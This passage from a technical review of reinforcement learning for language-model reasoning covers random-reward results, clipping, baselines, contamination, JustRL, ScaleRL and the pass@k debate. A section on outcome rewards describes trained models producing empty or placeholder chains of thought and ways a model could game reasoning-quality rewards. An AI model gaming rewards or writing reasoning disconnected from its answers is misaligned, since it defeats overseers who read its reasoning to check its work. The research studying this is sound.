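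$$\begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla_\theta\,\rho & \text{if } \rho < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le \rho \le 1.2 \\ -\mu\,\nabla_\theta\,\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is the probability of a positive advantage times its average size. If half the responses have an advantage of +1 and half −1, $\mu$ is 0.5.

By itself, this effect only discourages change in either direction. But rare tokens soon reach the upper limit, while very likely ones never do. DAPO raised the upper limit because of this asymmetry. A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 never gets the downward push, but it gets an upward push if it falls below 0.68. Likely tokens can therefore drift upward freely, while clipping holds rare ones down. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the likely behaviour happens to be code reasoning, which also works well.

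Extending this explanation from single tokens to habits, such as writing code, remains a conjecture. Only tokens that start with a probability above about 0.83 cannot reach their ceiling. If the choice between code and plain language depended on a single token with a probability of 0.65, that token could reach its ceiling of 0.78, and clipping would limit its increase too. The explanation fits best if the model is already nearly certain to write code on many questions.

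#### Removing the clipping

Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. They turned it off in the code, used all 1,024 responses in a single update, or cut the number of questions per step so that the whole batch was 128 responses. The last two methods make only one update per batch, so the ratio is still 1 at that update.

With clipping, random rewards increased code reasoning and added about 21 points. Without clipping, none of the three methods reliably improved performance in 650 steps. The average probability of the model's tokens also rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it, as the explanation predicts.

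The two methods with one update per batch weaken the test because they also made one-eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to change the model. Turning clipping off in the code kept the number of updates the same, but the results varied widely between repeat runs, and some of those runs reached high accuracy. An individual run can still drift toward higher accuracy when the average update is zero. Clipping may make the gain more reliable, but the experiment does not show that the gain requires it.

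Later papers also disagree about how much clipping explains. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, confirmed that clipping under spurious rewards makes a model's output more deterministic, but found that this added determinism is not enough to improve performance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, lists a rival explanation in which the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal and the model's strength matters instead. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

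*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the prompt matters. It trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve the math problem and show the reasoning. The two sets of prompts led to sharply different results, although neither contained a real problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper proposes that the instruction elicits useful behaviour and some random updates happen to reinforce it, which could happen in any model that already has such behaviour.

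### Baselines that depend on the prompt

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that the gains in this and several similar papers are partly illusory. They compared the starting scores in seven popular papers with Qwen's official results and with standardised evaluations, and found that most of the papers substantially underestimated the untrained models. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than a properly evaluated untrained one. They argue that better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could have produced the same improvements without training.

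Shao and colleagues' own data support much of this. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with five prompts before any training:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Responses with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| The prompt from *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| A detailed prompt from a standardised evaluation | 61.6% | 93.1% |
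| A paragraph of Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The main experiments used the default prompt, which gave the lowest score. The random-reward run finished at about 70.8%, only two points above the untrained model's score when prompted with a paragraph of meaningless Latin. A follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team presents the Latin prompt as a finding in its own right. Nobody would have chosen that prompt as a baseline in advance, but even using the ordinary prompt from *SimpleRL-Zoo* for the baseline removes nearly two-thirds of the apparent gain.

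The table also answers part of the objection, because readability explains only some of the variation in accuracy between prompts. The Latin text had higher accuracy than the detailed prompt despite having fewer readable answers, and the same was true of "Math Problem:" compared with the default. If training mainly taught the model to put its answer where the grader could find it, the prompts with the most readable answers should have had the highest accuracy.

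A low baseline inflates the gains from true and random labels by the same amount, so the comparison between rewards still holds. The main conclusion becomes stronger, because an ability that a different prompt can bring out was clearly present before training. But baseline errors distort estimates of how much reinforcement learning added. The Dr. GRPO experiments had the same problem when DeepSeek's template suppressed most of a Qwen model's starting ability.

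### Test questions in the pretraining data

Another objection is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included the test problems. MATH-500 comes from a dataset published in 2021, years before the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave the model the first 60% of each problem's text, and the model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems (273 of 500), according to the summary in *Checking the Checkers*. Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8% (19). On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training with spurious rewards activates "memorization shortcuts".

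Results on newer questions suggest the same thing. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from true labels and about 10 from each of the format, incorrect and random rewards. On AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release, true labels were clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Because the test has only 30 questions, Shao and colleagues warn that differences under about two points may mean nothing. Gains were also smaller on AIME 2025 across models and rewards, so part of the drop could be because the questions were harder.

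Memorised answers can't be the full explanation, however, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B still got questions right after researchers changed the numbers. The Interconnects post suggests that Qwen may have trained on the same questions with altered numbers. This would teach the model a procedure for each type of question, and probably a habit of carrying it out in code. When Shao and colleagues rewrote questions with a different story around them, the model stopped using code.

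Contamination also doesn't explain by itself why random rewards raise the score, since the model had already memorized the same material before this training. Something in the training or the prompt must make the model use that material more. If code reasoning is how the model does this, as it could be, the two explanations are compatible. Chen et al. argue that spurious rewards can also help without contamination. Their evidence includes a check that their training questions do not appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. However, that list may be incomplete, and contaminated test questions are a more serious concern for a benchmark score than contaminated training questions.

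### Habits that a correctness reward needs

Even an accurate reward may achieve little if the model lacks a useful habit. In *Cognitive behaviors that enable self-improving reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to Qwen and Llama on the number game Countdown, and Qwen improved much more. They then fine-tuned Llama on worked examples of backtracking from dead ends and checking results. After that, reinforcement learning improved Llama too, even when the examples ended in wrong answers.

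An example with a wrong answer can't teach the model the solution, so the model must have learned from the way of working it showed. The correctness reward could then reinforce backtracking and checking because they sometimes appeared in successful responses. DeepSeek and Moonshot both chose cold-start examples that showed such behaviour, and this experiment suggests that showing it may matter more than whether each example is right. Countdown is a favourable case, though, because trying combinations and abandoning the bad ones is an obvious way to play it.

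Reinforcement learning does not always strengthen a model's most accurate way of solving problems. *Echo Chamber* (2025) studied small models with known pretraining data, some of it math solutions written as code. Models with 150 million parameters usually ended up using only the code format. But a model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on a mixture of code and ordinary solutions, ended up writing mostly plain-language solutions, although its code solutions were more accurate at the start. Qwen2.5-Math-7B benefited because its most common way of solving problems was also its more accurate one.

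### An audit of where the gain comes from

If random rewards can raise a score, a natural way to measure the value of correct ones is to subtract the random-reward score from the true-label score. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, argues that this difference still mixes two effects. Gao adds a run that rewards agreement with the majority answer in each group and splits the total gain into three parts:

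$$a_{\text{true}} - a_{\text{start}} = \underbrace{(a_{\text{random}} - a_{\text{start}})}_{\text{null}} + \underbrace{(a_{\text{majority}} - a_{\text{random}})}_{\text{elicitation}} + \underbrace{(a_{\text{true}} - a_{\text{majority}})}_{\text{reward design}}$$

Here $a$ is accuracy before training or after training with each reward. The equation holds by cancellation. Whatever the majority-vote reward adds can be interpreted as coming from the model's existing tendencies, because a majority vote needs no answer key. Only the last term requires knowing which answers are right.

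Gao estimated the parts mainly in a simulation that represents each problem by one number, the chance that the model's most common answer is correct:

| Chance that the most common answer is correct | Elicitation (points) | Reward design (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −7.6 | +26.9 |
| 50% | +7.9 | +20.7 |
| 80% | +11.6 | +0.7 |

Rewarding the majority answer produces nearly all of the gain when the model is usually right, but when the model is usually wrong it makes the model more confidently wrong, which true labels then have to reverse. The same difference between true and random rewards can therefore mean very different things for two models. At the 80% level, only about 5% of that difference comes from reward design.

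The simulation can't settle what happened in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Gao presents simulations as re-audits of two published results, using strengths of 80% and 35% to resemble Qwen-Math and the OLMo and Llama models. Random rewards had almost no effect in the simulation, but they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21 points in the experiment. Because the simulation uses only one number per problem, it can't represent a habit such as code reasoning, which an update on one question could strengthen on all the others.

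Gao also trained two real models on grade-school math problems for 80 steps. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 44% and finished at 44% with random rewards, 48% with majority vote and 58% with true labels. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct started at 50% and finished at 48% with random rewards, 46% with majority vote and 52% with true labels. The test had only 50 problems, so the elicitation effects (majority vote compared with random rewards) were two questions gained for Qwen and one lost for Llama. Gao calls Qwen's prior stronger, although Llama had the higher starting score.

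Gao's runs are also a weak test of random rewards, because they stopped at 80 steps and included a KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting model. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen2.5-Math model of similar size began to benefit from random rewards only after 100 steps.

The decomposition is still useful and can be applied to Shao and colleagues' published figures. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points with true labels. Random rewards account for 21.4 of those points, majority vote for another 5.7 and the answer key for the last 2.0, so almost all of the gain for this model on this benchmark was available without the answer key. These figures are differences between single scores, measured from a disputed baseline. Shao and colleagues also computed their majority labels once, before training, whereas Gao's change with the model.

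### What a gain on Qwen can show

On some base models, then, a higher benchmark score after training does not show that the gain came from information in the correctness reward. In the experiments described earlier, the final Dr. GRPO recipe raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME 2024 score by about 27 points. Faulty rewards raised the same model's score on the same test by about ten points under a different recipe, so some of Dr. GRPO's gain might have appeared with any reward. A run with random rewards under the same settings would show how much. *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls, along with tests on several model families.

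Correctness does sometimes matter. True labels were the only reward that substantially improved OLMo2-7B, and they had the clearest advantage on questions newer than the model. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, spurious rewards kept strengthening the model's existing habit of reasoning in code, whereas true labels strengthened it at first and then weakened it as the model got better at reasoning in plain language. By step 150, 237 of 500 test responses contained Python under true labels, compared with 410 under random rewards.

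The runs were also short compared with R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, and Shao and colleagues limit their claim about latent abilities to the compute typical of open-source projects. According to the Interconnects post, much larger runs should teach models new behaviour. Reinforcing an existing habit can raise a model's score only until the model uses that habit nearly all the time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached that point with code reasoning within the first few hundred steps.

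## JustRL and ScaleRL: which supplements can be removed

Unlike the random-reward experiments, which replaced only the correctness reward, two projects from late 2025 kept that reward and removed other parts of the recipe. JustRL left out most of the supplements at once, while ScaleRL removed them one at a time, in runs long enough to show where performance levels off.

### One stage and fixed settings

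By autumn 2025, recipes for small reasoning models had become complicated. ProRL-V2, a successor to NVIDIA's ProRL, used nine training stages and varied the length limit and number of responses. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) suspected that some of these techniques mainly repair problems that other techniques cause. Their recipe is single-stage GRPO with fixed settings and a binary reward for correctness. It uses no KL penalty, length penalty, curriculum, difficulty filtering or dynamic sampling.

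They applied the same settings to two models with 1.5 billion parameters, using 32 GPUs for about 15 days each. The scores are averages over nine math tests:

| Starting model | Before | With JustRL | With a more elaborate recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.7% | 54.9% | 53.1% (ProRL-V2) |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 56.7% | 64.3% | 63.8% (QuestA, which adds partial solutions to questions as hints) |

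The ICLR 2026 blog-track version gives the first result as 54.5% in its abstract, but its table has the same 54.9%.

JustRL reports using half the compute of the elaborate recipes, but this depends on assuming that dynamic sampling discards half of the responses. The paper estimates compute by multiplying the number of responses by the maximum length, then doubles the totals for ProRL-V2 and QuestA to account for the discarded responses. Without the doubling, ProRL-V2 comes to about 138 billion tokens and JustRL to about 144 billion. Some increase is reasonable, since many groups are all correct or all wrong and so get discarded, but nobody measured the share for these runs. The safer conclusion is that JustRL matched ProRL-V2 with similar or less compute.

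### Adding techniques back

JustRL also tests whether two common techniques improve its recipe for the DeepSeek model, in runs of more than 3,000 steps. Adding DAPO's penalty for approaching the length limit lowered the plateau on AIME 2024 from 55% to 50%. Also adding a more lenient answer checker, which accepts more correct answers in unusual formats, lowered it to 45%.

*JustRL* suggests that the length penalty made the model settle on short responses before it had explored enough. The entropy of its output fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 in the original run. According to the paper's blog-track version, responses in all three runs ended up similar in length, so the penalty lowered accuracy without making the final model much briefer. The scores diverged only after about 2,000 steps, so the penalty would have looked harmless in a shorter experiment.

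The result for the lenient checker is more surprising, because marking fewer correct answers wrong should make the reward more accurate. He and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that a strict checker pushes the model towards more careful computation by demanding precise formatting. If so, the strict checker partly rewarded formatting, and JustRL's simple reward specified more than correctness. They did not test this explanation, or the lenient checker without the length penalty.

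These are single runs on one small model, and other recipes have benefited from length penalties. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that a length penalty improved generalization and slowed the growth in response length. The penalty applies only to correct responses on questions where the model's pass rate is above a set threshold, so the model can still reason at length on hard questions.

The strength of the penalty matters too. *ExpThink* (2026) compared several strengths on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At the harshest setting, a correct but verbose answer received no reward, the same as a wrong one, and the model learned to give very short responses. The mildest setting raised accuracy by two to seven points on most tests compared with the default, but made responses more than 50% longer. JustRL's ablation is therefore evidence against adding the penalty it tested to JustRL's recipe, but only weak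 evidence about length penalties in general.

### Removed, or applied earlier?

JustRL still contains several supplements, and others had shaped the models and questions before its training began.

| Supplement | In JustRL's own training | Before it |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-start data | None | Both starting models had imitated reasoning traces from stronger models |
| Format | A prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, and the checker is strict | The traces showed the model how to separate reasoning from answer |
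| Language | No reward | DeepSeek had removed traces that mixed languages from its model's training data |
| Length | Responses stop at about 15,000 tokens | The traces taught long reasoning |
| Questions | No filtering or curriculum | DAPO's researchers had selected and rewritten the 17,000 questions |
| Clipping | Clip-higher, with an upper limit of 1.28 | – |

JustRL removed staged schedules, dynamic sampling and reference-model resets. Nothing in the table replaces them, so the experiment is good evidence that small models can reach these math scores without them.

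The cold-start data is different, because the DeepSeek model that JustRL started from had already been trained by imitation. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 and wrote responses of 7,000 to 8,000 tokens. JustRL's mean training reward started at about −0.6. Since rewards were 1 or −1, the model was already answering roughly 20% of the training questions correctly, which gave reinforcement learning plenty of correct reasoning to reinforce from the first step.

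*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a run that trained a base model with GRPO on the same DAPO questions, with no fine-tuning first. At the first step, the model answered 7% of the questions correctly, and 41% of its responses had no valid final answer. Over the run, the share of responses without a valid final answer fell to under 3%, the median response grew from 521 tokens to 3,917, and training accuracy levelled off at 50% to 54%.

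By contrast, JustRL's responses shrank to between 4,000 and 5,000 tokens in the first 1,000 steps. The length limit, which acts as a length penalty, probably contributed. The two runs used different models, so their accuracy isn't comparable. But the base-model run shows that reinforcement learning, not only fine-tuning, can teach a model to reason at length and finish with an answer. It also shows how much JustRL's starting models had already learned before reinforcement learning.

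The choice of questions can also determine whether a simple recipe works. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) trained models on math problems with variables that depend on one another, using rewards for the final answer and its format. The models learned to reason only when the training set included simple problems. JustRL could do without a curriculum partly because its starting models could already solve many of its questions.

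*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, the experiment in which an exact-match reward did worst, took its plain GRPO recipe from JustRL, but the researchers chose the prompt carefully before training. Replacing a verbose default prompt with a minimal one raised the untrained model's exact-match score 6.6-fold, and choosing among 12 variants raised it about another 1.7-fold. The best reinforcement learning run then raised the score from 0.092 to 0.352, or 3.8-fold, a smaller multiple than the prompt changes produced.

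### Measuring a ceiling

The blog-track version of *JustRL* also continued training the DeepSeek model from step 4,380 to step 4,860, and the average score stayed between 54.3% and 54.9%. *JustRL* suggests that this may be the model's ceiling without further techniques, or that the model may just need more training. BroRL, which samples 512 responses per question, reported 57.5% on AIME 2024 from the same starting model, compared with 52.6% for JustRL. BroRL used nearly five times JustRL's estimated compute, so its higher score could come from a higher ceiling or from longer training.

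Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, developed a way to separate these possibilities. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning math. They set aside 1,000 questions from the training collection and measured the model's pass rate on them every 100 steps. They then fitted this curve:

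$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent, $R(C)$ is the pass rate at that point, and $R_0$ is the starting pass rate. $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. Together, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ and $B$ determine the speed of training, which Khatri and colleagues call efficiency.

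The final recipe, ScaleRL, has a fitted ceiling of 0.610, with $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ at 2,542 GPU-hours and $B$ at 1.92. According to the formula, training achieves half of its eventual gain by 2,542 GPU-hours, 90% by 8,000 and 97% by 16,000.

Khatri and colleagues tested whether their fitted curve could predict later results. In their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 and gave a ceiling of 0.645. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 or 0.74, depending on how much of the early data they left out. Three repeat runs of ScaleRL differed little in their fitted ceilings, and Khatri and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

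### What moved the ceiling and what changed the speed

Khatri and colleagues first changed one choice at a time in a simpler baseline, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. The baseline was GRPO with clip-higher and no KL penalty, and it cut off overlong reasoning by inserting a sentence telling the model that time was up and it should answer. Before reinforcement learning, they had fine-tuned the model on about 32 billion tokens of reasoning traces, counting repeats. Neither JustRL nor ScaleRL includes a run that starts from a model not trained on such traces.

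The clearest gain came from using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The higher precision reduces the mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them.

Replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO, a loss from the developer MiniMax, also raised the ceiling considerably. DAPO's clipping drops some tokens from the update, while CISPO keeps those tokens and caps their weight. With a cap of 5, for example, a token with a ratio of 10 contributes with a weight of 5. CISPO gave similar results with caps of 4, 5 and 8, but changing the upper clipping limit in DAPO's loss changed the ceiling.

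Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into ScaleRL, then ran leave-one-out experiments. Each run starts from the full recipe, reverts one component to its baseline version and trains for 16,000 GPU-hours.

| Choice in ScaleRL | Effect when added to the baseline | Effect of reverting it in ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit precision in the last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | Ceiling within 0.02 |
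| CISPO instead of DAPO's loss | Much higher ceiling | Ceiling within 0.02, but slower |
| Leaving unanimous groups out of the batch | Higher ceiling | Ceiling within 0.02 |
| Averaging the loss over each question's tokens | Highest ceiling of three methods | Ceiling within 0.02 |
| Dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation | About the same as GRPO's or Dr. GRPO's method | Ceiling within 0.02 |
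| Interruptions instead of a length penalty | Not compared | Ceiling within 0.02 |

To compare speeds, Khatri and colleagues refitted the curves with the same ceiling for all the runs. $B$ was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO's loss. By the formula, getting from half of the gain to 90% of it takes $9^{1/B}$ times as much compute, or about 3.0 times with CISPO and 3.5 times with DAPO's loss.

Precision mattered a lot in the first experiments but little in the second. Khatri and colleagues say that higher precision prevents instability in losses like GRPO's and DAPO's, and CISPO apparently tolerates that instability better. If two components protect against the same problem, removing either one may do no harm even though removing both would. The leave-one-out results therefore don't show that a developer could remove all of these components together. Precision mattered again when Khatri and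 colleagues used ScaleRL to train Scout, a much larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family.

It is therefore misleading to say that a supplement changes the ceiling or the speed without naming the rest of the recipe. The ScaleRL paper is inconsistent about the curriculum. Its abstract lists the curriculum among choices that mainly affect speed, but in the first set of experiments, permanently dropping questions with a pass rate of at least 90% raised the ceiling.

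Three larger changes raised ScaleRL's ceiling. Allowing about 32,000 tokens per response instead of 14,000 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, and increasing the batch from 768 responses to 2,048 raised it by the same amount. Training Scout, a larger model, raised it to 0.710. JustRL's length limit may therefore affect its final score more than many of the techniques it leaves out.

The length penalty hurt performance less in ScaleRL than in JustRL, where it lowered the AIME score by five points. The experiments differ in model size, test and comparison run, so the results don't contradict each other. But Khatri and colleagues found that runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 had nearly identical entropy at each step, even though the larger batch gave much better results on other tests. So low entropy alone is weak evidence for He and colleagues' explanation of why the penalty hurt performance.

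### How an early leader can finish lower

Consider two invented recipes, both starting from a pass rate of 30% and both with $B = 2$. The fast recipe has a ceiling of 55% and reaches half of its gain at 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow recipe has a ceiling of 65% but needs 3,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. The formula gives these pass rates:

| GPU-hours | Fast recipe (invented) | Slow recipe (invented) |
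|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5% | 33.5% |
| 2,000 | 50.0% | 40.8% |
| 4,000 | 53.5% | 52.4% |
| 8,000 | 54.6% | 60.7% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 63.8% |

The fast recipe scores higher at 4,000 GPU-hours, so an ablation that stopped there and compared final scores would favor it. The slow recipe overtakes it about 400 hours later and ends nearly nine points ahead. The slow recipe was already improving faster before the cutoff, gaining 11.6 points between 2,000 and 4,000 hours while the fast one gained only 3.5. A developer who has only 4,000 GPU-hours should still choose the fast recipe.

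Khatri and colleagues' run with the longer length limit behaves much like the slow recipe. Their fitted curves imply that at 4,000 GPU-hours, that run had made about 12% of its eventual gain, while the run with the shorter limit had made about 70%. Short ablations can therefore be biased against supplements whose benefits appear late. A table like DAPO's, which reports one score after each addition, can't show whether an addition raised the score that training can eventually reach or only sped up training.

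### Tests on other models and tasks

Extrapolating a curve helps only if the run is long enough to show where the curve bends. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO and fitted two curves to the first 200 steps. One was Khatri and colleagues' curve, and the other had no ceiling and gained the same number of points every time compute doubled. Both fitted the data very well and were often almost indistinguishable.

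Cheng and colleagues continued the runs to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. The run trained only on math followed the curve without a ceiling more closely, while the run trained on math and code began to level off, as Khatri and colleagues' curve predicted. So a good fit at step 200 could not show whether a ceiling was near. Predictions were reliable for math but much less so for coding and planning, whereas Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curves only to questions like those used in training.

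Extrapolation has also worked on agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used runs on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to predict how best to divide the training budget of a 14-billion-parameter model with at least four times as much compute. Training with the predicted division led to about 51% success, compared with 47% for a rule adapted from pretraining and 43% for a naive one. This supports using small runs to plan larger ones, though it doesn't test ScaleRL's ceilings.

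*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that no single straight-line law on logarithmic scales held throughout training for agents in environments such as the game Craftax. It argues against expecting scaling laws in every reinforcement learning environment. Those agents are not language models, so the result does not refute ScaleRL, but it is a reason to check each new task.

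Neither JustRL nor ScaleRL varied pretraining, which may matter more than many of the supplements they removed. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared models with different amounts of pretraining. Those with lower pretraining loss, meaning better text prediction, scored higher after reinforcement learning. The correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.93 to −0.99 and was stronger after more reinforcement learning. Most of the runs ended well before scores levelled off, so it is unclear whether better pretraining raises the ceiling, speeds up training or only gives the model a higher starting score.

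## What correctness rewards do to the reasoning itself

The JustRL and ScaleRL experiments scored recipes by how often the final answer was right. A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, or settle on the answer first and then write reasoning that played no part in choosing it. Both are problems for anyone who reads a chain of thought to check a model's work. The correctness reward for a right answer is the same however the model reached it, so any improvement in the reasoning is a side effect.

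In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether that side effect occurs. (This Yu is not the first author of DAPO.) They asked whether the answer depends on the reasoning, and whether a reader could reach one definite answer from the reasoning.

### Two measures of reasoning

The first measure is Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR. Cut the chain of thought off after its first $k$ tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it originally gave. Compare this with $p_T$, the probability after all $T$ tokens, and average over every cutting point:

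$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. With base-2 logarithms, it reaches 1 when one probability is 0 and the other is 1. Suppose the answer has a probability of 10% for the first four-fifths of the reasoning, then jumps to 90%. The divergence between 10% and 90% is about 0.53, so CIR is about 0.42. If the model gives the answer a 90% probability throughout, CIR is 0.

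CIR also depends on when the answer becomes settled. If the jump came after the first tenth of the reasoning, CIR would be only 0.05, even though the answer depended entirely on that first tenth. A model that solves a problem quickly and spends the rest of its response rechecking would therefore score low.

The second measure is Sufficiency of Reasoning, or SR. Software deletes the final answer from the chain of thought. A verifier model, GPT-4o-mini, then tries to work out the answer from the reasoning, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A low score is good evidence of vague reasoning, but a high score doesn't show that the reasoning is right, because clear steps towards a wrong answer can also score 1.

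### Higher accuracy without better reasoning

Yu and colleagues ran GRPO with a correctness reward on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can check. The tasks include small Sudoku grids, matrix rotation, word sorting and geometry. The main model was the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-3B, which could already solve some questions of each type. They trained it separately on each task, with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning per response.

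CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model had mostly settled on its answer before it began to reason. Scores before and after training were correlated (0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR), so the starting model's habits influenced whether the trained model's reasoning was useful.

Some of the resulting chains of thought are nearly empty. On the small Sudoku puzzles, the trained model restated the rules, said it would deduce the missing numbers, and immediately gave its answer. After training on the number puzzle Futoshiki, Llama-3.2-3B wrote "reasoning process here", placeholder text from the prompt. A correctness reward doesn't favor replacing the placeholder unless doing so produces more right answers.

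The reasoning tended to become empty on tasks where it apparently wasn't helping. Yu and colleagues trained separate copies of the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the reasoning models were on average about five points less accurate than the direct ones. On tasks where at least one of the measures ended high, the reasoning models were 18 points more accurate.

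Gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (0.57) but not clearly with gains in CIR (0.17). Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy increased by more than 50 points.

The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks. With the 7-billion-parameter model, SR generally improved, but CIR stayed near zero on some tasks. Switching to the Dr. GRPO update rule made little difference on the five tasks where Yu and colleagues tried it.

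The same kind of training gave better results on competition math. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, it raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. These problems are hard to answer without working through them, so useful reasoning earns more reward.

### Two ways to repair the reasoning

Yu and colleagues took eight of the tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and fine-tuned the model on a few worked examples before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the examples. The fine-tuning covered only the reasoning text, not the final answers. The approximate scores at the end of reinforcement learning were:

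| Worked examples | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Just two examples made a large difference to SR. This is less surprising given that o3-mini was prompted for steps that a verifier could follow to the same answer. The examples demonstrated the property that SR measures, whereas DeepSeek had designed R1's cold-start data mainly for readability.

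Accuracy also improved. It levelled off at around 30% without worked examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with larger sets of them. The correctness reward would therefore have favoured the step-by-step method all along, but it could reinforce that method only after the model had produced it, which didn't happen without the examples.

The other repair needs no worked examples. Yu and colleagues added either SR or CIR to the correctness reward, and a weight of 1 worked best for each. Rewarding either measure raised both, and final accuracy was about the same as with the correctness reward alone. Three more runs with the CIR reward at a weight of 0.8 also reached similar final accuracy, although the correctness-only run learned faster at first. They did not repeat the SR runs because calling the verifier model was expensive.

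The added rewards encourage the model to show its working and use it, but they contain no information about how to solve the task. That may be why they left accuracy unchanged while the worked examples raised it. The added rewards also did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks the model could almost never solve.

A model can game either reward. It could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also scored the trained models with a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. A model could raise CIR by becoming worse at answering early. An answer can also depend on reasoning that makes no sense. In one published example, a CIR-trained model fills two lists with apparently arbitrary numbers and then gives 557 as the answer.

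### The pass@k dispute

Other researchers have asked whether correctness rewards teach new reasoning at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a question is correct. If training teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should still beat its base model when both get hundreds of attempts.

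Training with correctness rewards usually didn't let models solve problems that their base models couldn't. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (pass@1), but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On Minerva, a set of science and math questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at $k=128$. The pattern also appeared in programming and in math problems with images. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

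Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model solves one question 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both questions, while the trained model solves only one, so average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

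Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes a model better at producing solutions it could already find, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. They found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts per problem ($k$) they tested.

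Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and found little difference in how far the trained model's pass@1 fell short of the base model's pass@256. On questions like those used in training, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting point.

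### Counting only sound solutions

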